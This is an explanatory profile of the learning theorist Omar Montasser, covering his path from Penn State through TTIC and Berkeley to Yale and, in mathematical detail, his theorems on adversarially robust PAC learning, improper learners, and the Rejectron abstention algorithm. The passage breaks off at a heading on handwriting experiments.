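# Omar Montasser: career and research from TTIC to Yale

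## Who is Omar Montasser, and what problem does he work on?

Omar Montasser is an assistant professor of statistics and data science at Yale University. He works in learning theory, the part of computer science concerned with what a machine can learn from examples and how many examples it needs. Image classifiers and similar systems make mistakes when somebody deliberately alters their inputs, often by too little for a person to notice. Much of Montasser's work examines whether a machine can learn a classifier that withstands such alterations, and how much data it needs to do so. His results are mostly theorems, with occasional experiments.

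### From Penn State to Yale

Montasser took a five-year combined bachelor's and master's programme in computer science and engineering at Penn State. In a profile by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), he recalled that his main interest at Penn State was complexity theory, the study of what computers can and cannot compute efficiently. On his website, he says he worked during those years with Sean Hallgren on quantum computational complexity and with Daniel Kifer on machine learning.

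The work with Kifer led to a paper at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. *Predicting Demographics of High-Resolution Geographies with Geotagged Tweets* (Montasser and Kifer, 2017) used tweets that carried a location to estimate how many people of each gender and each racial or ethnic group live in a census block group, a unit far smaller than a county. On data held out from training, their method reached an average correlation of 0.671 for gender and 0.692 for race, compared with 0.389 and 0.569 for an older approach that they adapted to the task. No other paper on his website's publication list looks much like this one.

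Montasser probably began his doctorate at TTIC, a graduate institute for computer science, in the autumn of 2017. A University of Chicago biography for the university's workshop *Rising Stars in Data Science* (2021), held on 11 and 12 November, describes him as a fifth-year PhD student. Nathan Srebro was his adviser, and the other members of his thesis committee were Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke and Adam Tauman Kalai. The thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), is dated May 2023, though the alumni list on TTIC's *Research Group* page for Srebro gives June.

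In the acknowledgments, Montasser wrote that Srebro gave him the freedom to work on what interested him, helped him develop a taste in problems and in how to formulate them, and sharpened his thinking. He also thanked Srebro for improv classes. Hanneke, then a research assistant professor in Srebro's group, taught him learning theory, largely in meetings of two hours or more in which they sat and thought about a problem. Montasser judged that his doctorate would have been far less productive without Hanneke. Blum's arrival at TTIC as professor and chief academic officer was one of the main reasons Montasser chose the institute. Blum then became a mentor and co-author, and Montasser wrote that watching him advise students inspired him.

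The thesis's bibliographical notes support this acknowledgment. Five of the eight research chapters draw on papers that Montasser wrote with Hanneke and Srebro. Blum co-authored work behind two chapters, and Kalai co-authored the paper behind one.

During his doctorate, Montasser spent the summer of 2019 in the programme on the foundations of deep learning at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. In the summer of 2020 he interned remotely with the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research in Redmond. His host, Suriya Gunasekar, had been a research assistant professor at TTIC.

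After his doctorate, Montasser spent a year at UC Berkeley as a FODSI-Simons postdoctoral researcher, a post shared by the Simons Institute and the Foundations of Data Science Institute, and worked there on multi-distribution learning. He then moved to Yale. He had written on his old TTIC homepage that he would start there in July 2024, which is consistent with later accounts of a single year at Berkeley.

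Montasser told TTIC that he had known he wanted to keep doing research, "whether in academia or industry", but decided on a university career only while going through the job market. He realised then how much he valued choosing his own topics and how rewarding he found teaching. He now describes teaching as a way of seeing familiar material from other angles.

### Honours

Montasser's best-known honor came in 2019, when his paper with Hanneke and Srebro, *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, won a best student paper award at COLT, the main annual conference on learning theory. The award is reserved for papers whose primary contributors are full-time students. COLT gave two that year, both to papers Srebro co-authored.

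Machine learning conferences also choose a minority of accepted papers for talks, and several of Montasser's papers have been chosen. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), on which Montasser was the fourth author, had a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest meetings. For NeurIPS 2022, Montasser lists two orals, a paper with Hanneke and Srebro that characterises robust learnability and a paper with Han Shao and Blum on learning under transformation invariances. The tweet paper was an oral at AAAI. The 2021 Rising Stars workshop was also selective, with a cohort of doctoral students and postdocs from more than fifteen institutions.

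### Adversarial examples, and why he studies them

A program that decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign receives the photograph as a long list of numbers, a few for each pixel. Somebody who knows how the program works can often change those numbers so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the program gives a different answer. An input altered so that a trained classifier mislabels it is called an adversarial example. The alteration can also be physical. In the introduction to his thesis, Montasser cites work in which researchers put small stickers on real traffic signs to fool self-driving cars.

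The attack comes at test time, after training. In the basic version of the problem, the training photographs are clean, so the learner has to prepare for alterations it has not seen. Defending against an attacker who corrupts the training data is a separate problem.

His stated reasons for working on this are practical. He wrote in his thesis that current systems are "brittle" in applications such as medical imaging and self-driving cars, and that people's growing reliance on machine learning calls for models that perform well under unintended conditions, whether an adversary or nature causes them. The best robust accuracy he could cite was only about 66% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and about 38% on the larger ImageNet. He also thought the traditional theory of machine learning did not explain when robust learning is possible or provide algorithms with a guarantee.

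He also wrote that a theoretical understanding could "fundamentally change the modern practice of machine learning". His talk abstracts are more modest and more useful. In *Learning Predictors Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2022), a seminar talk at the University of Illinois Chicago, he offered two insights for practice. The first is that designers should move away from the standard training recipe. The second concerns what a robust learner needs access to, such as whether it can use an existing algorithm that has no robustness as a component. Theorists measure the efficiency of such a scheme by counting oracle calls, where each call is one use of the existing algorithm as a black box.

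On AI risk at large, or on AI policy, the thesis introduction, Montasser's website and the TTIC profile contain no statement by him.

### The problem in exact terms

For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the adversary may present at test time. For images, U(x) is often the set of all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small amount γ. This is a crude stand-in for "imperceptible", since it excludes a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Montasser's theory mostly lets U(x) be any nonempty set.

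The quantity to keep small is the robust risk of a classifier h. Write y for the correct label of x, either +1 (stop sign) or −1 (anything else), and let D be the unknown distribution from which labelled photographs come. Then

R(h; D) = E { sup over z in U(x) of 1(h(z) ≠ y) },

where E averages over a random labelled photograph (x, y) from D, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The supremum, "sup", picks out the worst case. It equals 1 as soon as a single z in U(x) fools the classifier, however many others do not. The robust risk is therefore the probability that a random photograph has at least one allowed perturbation that h mislabels. If U(x) contains only x itself, the adversary can do nothing and the formula reduces to the ordinary error rate.

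A toy classifier shows the difference between ordinary error and robust risk. Suppose a program computes the average redness of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, and answers "stop sign" whenever that average is at least a threshold t = 0.50. The adversary may change the redness of each pixel by at most 0.05, so the average also moves by at most 0.05. The program correctly labels a stop sign with an average redness of 0.52, but the adversary can change the answer by lowering the average by 0.03, to 0.49. The photograph therefore counts in full towards the robust risk, though it adds nothing to the ordinary error.

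#### Learning from examples

A learner needs a standard to aim at. In this theory, the standard is the best classifier in a family called the hypothesis class, H. In the toy case, H contains one classifier for each threshold t. In practice, H might contain every neural network with a given architecture.

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", defines success for a learner that receives m random labelled examples. Whatever distribution the examples come from, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is at most ε. "Probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" refers to ε. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner meets these requirements. Robust PAC learning uses the same definition but replaces the ordinary error with the robust risk.

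The definition has two versions. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H has zero robust risk, and the learner must get its robust risk down to ε. For the redness rule, this would hold if every stop sign scored at least 0.55 and every other sign at most 0.40, because a threshold of t = 0.50 would then classify every sign correctly after any shift of up to 0.05. Real signs don't separate this cleanly, since no-entry signs are red too. The agnostic setting therefore doesn't assume that any classifier in H is perfect, and the learner must come within ε of the best one's robust risk.

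Whether ordinary PAC learning is possible depends on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points, d, that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. The redness thresholds have d = 1. A single photograph can get either label, depending on where t is set. But if two photographs have redness 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold labels the first a stop sign and the second not, so the class can't produce all four possible labellings. A richer class answers "stop sign" when the redness lies between two limits, a and b. It can produce all four labellings of two photographs, but with three it can't label the outer two stop signs and the middle one not, so d = 2.

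A hypothesis class that can label any number of points in every possible way can fit any training data, so fitting the training data is no evidence that it will do well on new data. The classical theorem makes this precise by showing that a hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Such a class can be learned by choosing the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.

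#### The standard recipe and its limits

The obvious way to carry that method over is robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM. It chooses the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training data. In symbols, it picks the h that minimises

(1/m) Σ sup over z in U(xᵢ) of 1(h(z) ≠ yᵢ),

with the sum running over the m training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).

Suppose the training set holds three stop signs, with redness 0.52, 0.60 and 0.70, and two other signs, with redness 0.30 and 0.38. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.45 both separate the two groups without error, so ordinary training could choose either. RERM rules out 0.50, because the adversary can push the first stop sign below it, and allows 0.45, because the adversary can't push any of the five signs across it.

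Nobody can run this minimisation exactly for a neural network. Adversarial training, the usual defence in practice, approximates it. The algorithm searches for an alteration of each training image that the current network handles badly, adjusts the network to label the altered image correctly, and repeats. The search can miss the worst alteration, and the adjustment uses a smooth substitute for the count of errors. Montasser still treats the two as the same approach. In the abstract of an October 2020 talk, which Caltech posted as *TCS+ Talk*, he describes RERM as "also known as adversarial training" and adds that it is proper, which is the property that matters most for his own results.

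A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several members. This freedom doesn't help with the redness thresholds, because a majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is just the middle threshold. It does help with pairs of limits. Suppose three classifiers accept redness from 0.1 to 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.9, and from 0.7 to 0.9. Their majority vote accepts redness from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9 but not in between, which no single pair of limits can do.

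In ordinary PAC learning, the distinction between proper and improper learning does not affect which classes are learnable, because the classical method is proper and works for every class of finite VC dimension. Researchers had also ignored the distinction in robust learning. Montasser describes their guarantees as relying on uniform convergence. RERM works when this property holds, because with enough data every classifier in the class has nearly the same robust risk on the training set as on new examples.

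Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that robust error carries over from training data to new data much less well than ordinary error does. This could mean that such problems are not robustly learnable at all, or that they are learnable but not always by proper learners. Montasser and colleagues proved in the prize-winning paper that classes of finite VC dimension are robustly learnable, but that some of them require an improper learner.

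## What did the award-winning 2019 paper prove?

In the 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, and so every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, is also robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation set. Robust learning may take far more data, and the learner may have to be improper, meaning that it outputs a predictor outside the class. They also gave an example of a class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however much data it has.

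### What researchers relied on before 2019

Earlier guarantees for RERM relied on uniform convergence. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) defined the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which a class can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures. They showed that if this number is finite, RERM learns the class robustly, and the data it needs grows at most roughly in proportion to the number.

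For linear separators, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, they found that the adversarial VC dimension equals the ordinary one when the adversary can move an input only a bounded distance, by any of the usual measures. RERM is then a sound method, and its guarantee is no worse than it would be without an adversary.

They also found a class for which the two dimensions differ. Its inputs are the points of a grid with N coordinates, and each classifier labels one grid point positive and all the others negative. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points positive. But if the adversary can shift every coordinate by one step, the adversarial VC dimension is at least N. This removes the guarantee for RERM as N grows, but it doesn't prove that RERM fails or settle whether some other method would succeed.

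### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues built their own class with such a gap, and a small version of it fits in a table. It uses two photographs of stop signs, x₁ and x₂, so different that they have no altered version in common. The points p and q are altered versions of x₁, and r and s are altered versions of x₂. This small class contains four classifiers, which answer +1 (stop sign) everywhere except at the points listed in the table.

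| Classifier | Altered photographs it labels −1 | Can the adversary fool it on x₁? | Can the adversary fool it on x₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | no | no |
| h₁₀ | p | yes | no |
| h₀₁ | r | no | yes |
| h₁₁ | q and s | yes | yes |

The VC dimension of this class is 1 because a single point such as p can get either label, but no two points can get all four combinations of labels. Points q and s always share a label, since h₁₁ labels both −1 and every other classifier labels both +1. For any other two of the four points, no classifier labels both −1. All remaining inputs always get +1.

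The last two columns still contain all four patterns of robust success and failure, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The same construction works for any number N of photographs, using 2^N classifiers, each with its own separate set of altered points. The VC dimension stays at 1, while the adversarial VC dimension is at least N.

The argument so far uses a different method to reach a result that Cullina and colleagues had already found. The new step was to prove that proper learners fail. Suppose there are three photographs of stop signs, and the learner must choose from the three classifiers that the adversary can fool on exactly one of them. If only two of the photographs ever occur, each with probability 1/2, then the classifier that can be fooled only on the third is perfect.

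A learner that sees one training example, say x₁, can't tell whether the missing photograph is x₂ or x₃. If it guesses wrong, its classifier has a robust risk of 1/2. It guesses wrong half the time, so its average robust risk is 1/4.

The general proof uses 3m photographs, of which 2m occur, and classifiers with exactly m weak spots. After m training examples, the learner still hasn't seen at least half of the photographs that occur, and it must choose where to put its m weak spots without knowing which of the unseen photographs occur. Its robust risk averages at least 1/4 over all the possible choices of 2m photographs, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/4 for at least one choice. Since robust risk can't exceed 1, this implies the paper's Lemma 3, that for every m there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which any proper learner with m examples can have a robust risk above 1/8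 with probability at least 1/7, even though some member of the class has zero robust risk.

Learners with only a limited amount of data fail on each of these classes. To build a single class on which learners fail however much data they have, Montasser and colleagues combined the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each built on its own group of photographs. They made every classifier wrong on all the groups except its own, so a learner gains nothing by using a classifier from another group. The combined class still has VC dimension 1.

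PAC learning requires a single sample size that works for all distributions, and no such size exists for a proper learner of this class. However, on any fixed distribution from the proof, a learner that keeps collecting examples will eventually see every photograph that occurs, and RERM will then succeed.

The class is artificial, since its classifiers differ at isolated points chosen for the proof. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the same gap exists for any particular class of neural networks. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, made the learner's task easier by comparing the learner with the best classifier facing a slightly stronger adversary. They still found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can handle, with perturbation sets that are ordinary balls in Euclidean space.

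### Why a vote helps

In the table, no two classifiers label the same point −1, so when any three vote, each point gets at most one vote for −1. The majority vote is therefore +1 everywhere, and the adversary can't fool it on either photograph. This works even for h₁₀, h₀₁ and h₁₁, each of which the adversary can fool individually.

With two photographs, the vote adds nothing because h₀₀ already answers +1 everywhere. The vote does add something in the class of three classifiers with one weak spot each, because it answers +1 everywhere and no member of the class does. A proper learner therefore can't output it.

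The voters must differ, because three copies of h₁₁ fail wherever h₁₁ fails. A general learner therefore has to find classifiers whose mistakes are spread out enough that only a minority of them are wrong on any altered version of any training photograph.

A simpler vote is enough when the comparison is with a stronger adversary. Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM once, then label each test input by a majority vote over the chosen classifier's answers in a small region around it.

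### The dual VC dimension and the amount of data

The bound for the improper learner depends on the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. This dual dimension is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some input.

For the classifiers that answer "stop sign" when a photograph's redness lies between two limits, d* and d are both 2. One such classifier might have limits 0.1 and 0.5, and another 0.3 and 0.8. Both accept a redness of 0.4 and both reject 0.05. Only the first accepts 0.2, and only the second accepts 0.6. All four combinations of answers occur, so d* is at least 2. Three classifiers would need eight combinations, but their six limits divide the redness scale into at most seven stretches, each with a single combination, so d* is less than 3.

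In the realizable setting, Montasser and colleagues proved that a sample of size

m = O( (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ) )

is enough, where O(…) leaves out a constant factor. Apart from the logarithms, the main term is d·d*/ε.

The size of this bound depends heavily on the class. Patrick Assouad showed in 1983 that the dual VC dimension d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach that value, so the bound is exponential in d at worst. For d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047, which makes the product d·d* equal to 20,470. For linear separators, d* is only proportional to d, so the bound is roughly quadratic. If d* equals d, the product for d = 10 is 100.

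### How the learner works

The algorithm adapts a method that Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff published in 2016 for ordinary learning. Suppose some classifier in the class is robustly correct on all m training photographs.

The learner first runs RERM on every subset of n photographs, where n is a fixed multiple of d. Each run gives a classifier that is robustly correct on its n photographs, though perhaps on few others. These classifiers form the pool from which the learner will choose its voters.

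It then inflates the training set by adding every altered version of every photograph, with the label of the original. A vote that correctly labels the whole inflated set has no robust errors on the original training data. But the inflated set may be infinite, and the next steps require a finite one.

To get a finite set, the learner groups together the altered photographs that exactly the same members of the pool get wrong. Any vote among pool members is then either right on every photograph in a group or wrong on all of them, so the learner keeps one from each group. The dual VC dimension limits the number of groups to about (m/d) raised to the power d·d*, up to a constant inside the brackets.

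The next step is boosting, a standard way to combine weak classifiers into an accurate vote. Boosting puts weights on the points, picks a classifier that does reasonably well under those weights, and then shifts weight towards the points the classifier got wrong. The paper's version needs a classifier with weighted error below 1/3 in every round.

The pool always contains a suitable classifier. Ordinary PAC learning theory implies that, for any weights, the finite set contains n points such that any classifier in the class that gets them all right has a weighted error below 1/3. Each of these points is an altered version of a training photograph. RERM has already run on the corresponding originals, and its output is right on all their altered versions, including these n points. That output therefore has a weighted error below 1/3, and it is in the pool.

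After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are right at each point. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so there may be many voters. The learner keeps only a sample of them, with size of order d*. With a suitable sample, the share of correct votes at each point changes by less than 1/18, so it stays above 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2 and the majority vote is still right everywhere. Without this step, the bound would be larger by a factor of about d.

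It remains to show that the vote does well on new photographs. The argument uses compression, meaning that a few training examples are enough to reconstruct the whole vote. Each voter comes from n examples, and there are about d* voters, so the number of examples needed, k, is of order d·d*. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that one can rebuild from k of the m examples, and that has no robust errors on the training set, has robust risk at most

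(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

This works because the other m − k examples act as a test. A given classifier with robust risk above ε passes with probability below (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples, so if m is large enough, it is unlikely that any such classifier passes. The proof avoids the uniform convergence that earlier work needed because it does not require the training risk to be accurate for every classifier in the hypothesis class.

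If we ignore the constant, so that k = d·d*, and set δ = 0.01, a training set of 100,000 photographs guarantees a robust risk of about 1.2% when k = 100. The same guarantee takes about 30 million photographs when k = 20,470.

In the agnostic setting, the learner first uses RERM to find the largest subset of the training set on which some member of the class is robustly correct, then boosts the realizable learner on that subset. The sample size becomes of order d·d*/ε², again up to logarithmic factors.

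### What leaving the class buys, and what it costs

The advantage over proper learners is easiest to measure when perturbation sets have a maximum size, now called k. In 2018, Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour gave a bound that grew like k log k. The compression argument reduced this to roughly log k. The general bound above doesn't depend on k, but the negative construction shows that a proper learner sometimes needs a factor of log k. Attias and colleagues later proved a bound, included in Montasser's thesis, which implies that a factor of about log k is also enough for RERM.

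A factor of log k is large for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If the adversary can change each number by up to eight steps in either direction, k is 17^3072, and its logarithm to base 2 is about 12,600.

The improper learner requires too much computation to run on a realistic problem. It calls RERM on the order of m^d times, which for d = 10 and only 1,000 photographs is 10^30 calls, and its boosting step needs time and memory of order m^(d·d*). Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that their rule might not be practical. They suggested that practitioners look beyond RERM to improper methods such as bagging, which trains several classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

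### What the paper left open

The paper left open whether the exponential dependence on d was necessary. The negative result doesn't settle this, because it applies only to proper learners. Montasser and colleagues thought that a new analysis of their learner, or a different improper learner, might reduce the dependence to linear.

They also lacked a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for robust learning. A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary, as a simple example shows. Suppose the adversary can replace any photograph with any other, and the class contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite. Only the two classifiers that give every photograph the same label have any robustness. In the realizable setting, the learner can determine which of them to use from a single training example.

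"VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly" considers two replacements for the VC dimension. One is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way when each input's whole perturbation set must get a single label. This number must be finite for robust learning to be possible, but the paper gives a class for which it is zero and robust learning is still impossible. The example uses infinitely many pairs of photographs, each pair showing a stop sign and another sign that share one altered version. The classifiers disagree only about these shared versions, which they label in every possible combination. A learner that has seen neither photograph in a pair cannot know which label the shared version should get.

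The other replacement, the robust shattering dimension, counts common versions of this kind. The number of examples any robust learner needs is at least proportional to this dimension. Montasser and colleagues didn't know whether a finite dimension was also sufficient for robust learning.

Both main questions now have answers. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) defined a different dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that the exponential dependence was unnecessary.

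## What else did he work on with Srebro, Hanneke, Blum and others?

Montasser's publication list has eleven more papers from his TTIC years, though the last two came out after he left. He wrote four with Hanneke and Srebro, four with Blum and others, two with Srebro and others, and one with Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and Yael Kalai. Most are also about robust learning, but they give the learner something different to work with, such as an existing algorithm, a way to attack its own classifiers, or the test inputs.

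### With Hanneke and Srebro: robust learners from ordinary ones

The 2019 learner depends on RERM, which is hard to run, but ordinary learning algorithms are plentiful. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, proves that in the realizable setting a robust learner can use an ordinary one as a black box.

Their method runs one boosting loop inside another. The inner loop takes the place of RERM. It starts with a small set of training photographs, adds every altered version of each, and boosts the ordinary learner on the enlarged set. The resulting majority vote has no robust errors on the small set.

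The outer loop then boosts these votes on the full training set, much as the 2019 learner boosted the outputs of RERM, but it needs them only for the subsets it draws. Both loops keep only a random sample of their voters, so the 2019 compression argument still applies.

Let |U| be the largest number of altered versions that any input has. The number of calls to the ordinary learner is

O( (log m + log |U|)² + log(1/δ) ),

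and the number of training examples is about d·d*²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Here d and d* describe the set of classifiers that the ordinary learner can output. The bound on examples has one more factor of d* than the 2019 bound, but it doesn't depend on |U|. In the earlier method of Attias and colleagues, the number of calls grew faster than |U| itself.

Even the logarithm can be large. For the small colour images discussed earlier, log |U| is about 12,600, so the squared term is roughly 158 million, which is more neural networks than anyone could train.

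Montasser and colleagues also proved that some dependence on log |U| is unavoidable. For any reduction, there is a class and an ordinary learner that force it to make at least log |U| / log(2/ε) calls, even if the learner's possible outputs have VC dimension 1. With the same |U| and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,640 calls. The exact number remained open because the upper bound grows with the square of log |U|, and the lower bound only with log |U| itself.

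The reduction also needs time and memory proportional to |U| to list all the altered versions, although sampling them with chosen weights would avoid the list. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had shown in 2019 that, under certain plausible assumptions, some problems are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but computationally intractable to learn robustly, so no general reduction can be fast on every problem if those assumptions hold.

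Montasser and colleagues also considered a learner that can't list the possible alterations but can call an attack. The attack takes a classifier and a labelled photograph, and either confirms that the classifier is robust on that photograph or returns an altered version that fools it. A reduction that uses an ordinary learner may need |U| calls to the attack, where |U| is the number of possible alterations.

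An online learner, which updates its classifier after each example, does much better. If it makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that some member of the class labels correctly, then (2M/ε) log(M/δ) training examples are enough, and training needs at most that many calls to the learner and to the attack. When M is 100 and both ε and δ are 0.01, that is about 184,000, regardless of |U|.

The three authors developed this idea in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (COLT 2021), where the learner knows the adversary only through attack procedures. Montasser writes in his thesis that they showed online learning is necessary in that setting. With Surbhi Goel, Ilias Diakonikolas and Srebro, he also found computationally efficient robust learners for halfspaces (linear separators), including a case where random noise flips some training labels (ICML 2020).

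### With Hanneke and Srebro: an optimal learner

The 2019 paper had left open which classes are robustly learnable. In their NeurIPS 2022 paper, Montasser and colleagues gave an exact condition for this and a learner that is close to the best possible. They also showed that the 2019 learner can fail where another learner succeeds.

The 2019 learner is "local", meaning that it can use the altered versions of its training photographs but not those of any other photograph. Adversarial training is local too. Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies an input by a vote over random alterations of it, is not, because it uses the perturbation set at test time.

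Local learners fail on an example with many pairs of photographs, one of a stop sign and one of some other sign. Each pair also has an altered picture, which comes from only one of the two photographs, chosen by a coin toss. Every classifier in the class labels the original photographs correctly, and the class contains every combination of labels for the altered pictures.

Suppose 3m pairs occur equally often and a local learner has m training examples. It has seen neither photograph in at least two thirds of the pairs. For each of these pairs, it doesn't know which sign the altered picture shows, so it labels the picture wrong half the time. A wrong label makes it fail on one of the two photographs. Its robust risk therefore averages at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, however large m is.

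A learner that knows the whole perturbation set needs no training examples here, because it can match the altered picture to the original photograph and give that photograph's label. The class has infinite VC dimension, so the example is consistent with the 2019 theorem and doesn't show that local learners do badly on classes of finite VC dimension.

#### The global one-inclusion graph

The optimal learner adapts a tool that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed for ordinary learning. Their one-inclusion graph has a vertex for each way the class can label the training inputs and the test input together. An edge joins two labellings that differ on a single input. If they differ on the test input, the training data can't determine its label, so the learner uses the labelling that the edge's arrow points to. The arrows can be chosen so that at most d leave any vertex,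 which gives an expected error of at most d/n for n inputs.

With an adversary, the learner sees an altered version z instead of the original test input. Two altered versions of one photograph could then produce different graphs and different answers. Montasser and colleagues avoided this by building a single graph that doesn't depend on the data:

- Each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples that some classifier in the class labels robustly.
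- An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples, if their remaining examples have opposite labels but a common altered version z.

A learner that has trained on the n − 1 shared examples and then receives z can't tell which of the two remaining examples z came from, so the arrow on the edge determines the learner's prediction. A dataset's adversarial out-degree is the number of its examples for which at least one arrow points away from the dataset. These are the examples the learner could get wrong after training on the other n − 1. If no dataset has an adversarial out-degree above k, the learner's expected robust risk is at most k/n.

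The optimal learner uses the edge directions that minimize the largest adversarial out-degree. With 2n − 1 training examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n examples.

To prove this, Montasser and colleagues showed how to convert any rival learner into a set of arrows. They trained the rival on random draws from a dataset of 2n examples and pointed each edge towards the dataset whose remaining example the rival gets robustly right more than half the time. At most one end can qualify, because the rival gives z only one label and the two examples require opposite labels. A good rival therefore yields good arrows, and the optimal arrows are at least as good.

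The same graph defines the new complexity measure, D_U(H). It is the largest n for which the graph on datasets of size n has a finite part where every choice of arrows gives some dataset an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. A class is robustly learnable exactly when D_U(H) is finite. In the realizable setting, the sample complexity is D_U(H)/ε, up to logarithmic factors and a term for δ. In the agnostic setting, D_U(H)/ε² examples are enough, again up to such factors.

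The paper also gives an example of a robustly learnable class with infinite VC dimension that is more natural than the 2019 one. The class consists of linear separators on inputs with infinitely many features, and the adversary can change all but d of those features arbitrarily. A learner can ignore the features the adversary controls and learn from a number of examples proportional to d.

The result is much better as theory than as an algorithm. The graph can have infinitely many vertices, and the paper gives no efficient way to find the best arrows. D_U(H) is also hard to calculate because it depends on every possible choice of arrows.

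#### The three conjectures

Montasser and colleagues suspected that simpler measures would work, and they stated three conjectures:

1. For every class and perturbation set, the sample complexity of robust learning is proportional to the full-degree dimension, with constants that depend only on ε and δ. This dimension is the largest n for which the graph on datasets of size n has a finite part where every example in every dataset takes part in an edge.
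2. For every n, there are an input space, a class and a perturbation set for which the robust shattering dimension stays below a fixed constant but D_U(H) is at least n.
3. For every class and perturbation set, D_U(H) is at most a constant times the VC dimension.

The full-degree dimension involves no arrows, and it equals the VC dimension when the adversary can't change anything. If the second conjecture is true, the robust shattering dimension, which the 2019 paper proposed as a candidate, does not characterise robust learning. Montasser settled the third conjecture, which concerns the exponential gap left by the 2019 bound, in 2026. In 2022 the best general bound on D_U(H) was still about d·d*.

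The same authors had already studied another way to use information at test time. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (AISTATS 2022), the learner receives all the unlabeled test inputs together, and the adversary may have altered both the training and test inputs. In this setting, a simple algorithm has an error rate exponentially smaller than the best guarantee known at the time for a learner that doesn't see the test inputs in advance.

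### With Goldwasser and the Kalais: abstaining on strange inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues removed the perturbation set and allowed any test inputs. Their examples include spammers who put a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image to get it past a filter, and lung scans that show COVID-19 when all the training scans date from before 2019. The authors are listed alphabetically, so Montasser's fourth place doesn't indicate his share of the work.

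No classifier can be right on arbitrary inputs, so theirs may abstain. It needs to see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain, because otherwise an adversary who finds a single mistake can fill the test set with copies of it.

The learner first chooses a classifier h from n labelled examples. The adversary, who knows h and the learning algorithm, takes n honest test inputs and replaces any number of them. The learner then uses the resulting test set to decide which inputs to reject. The correct labelling rule must belong to the class and stay the same between training and testing.

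Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It chooses an h that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. It looks for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, it rejects every input on which they differ and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

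Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Step 2 takes one call to an ordinary learner that minimises training errors. The algorithm gives this learner the training examples with h's labels, each repeated n + 1 times, and the remaining test inputs with the opposite of h's labels.

When Rejectron stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test set, not counting rejected inputs. If it were wrong on more, the correct rule would itself be a suitable c and the algorithm would have continued. Rejectron also never rejects a training example. Since honest test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, it is unlikely to reject many of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the altered test set and the rejection rate on the original honest inputs are both at most

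ε* = √( (2d/n) log 2n ) + (1/n) log(1/δ),

where the logarithms are to base 2. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 6%. Ordinary learning has a faster rate of roughly d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a rate of √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes in their setting.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many of the adversary's own inputs the learner rejects. It also weakens quickly when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of 2% in both training and testing, no algorithm can guarantee errors and rejections both below 5%. Montasser and his coauthors warned against using the method for tasks such as classifying gender from faces, where it might reject some groups more often than others.

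#### The handwriting experiments

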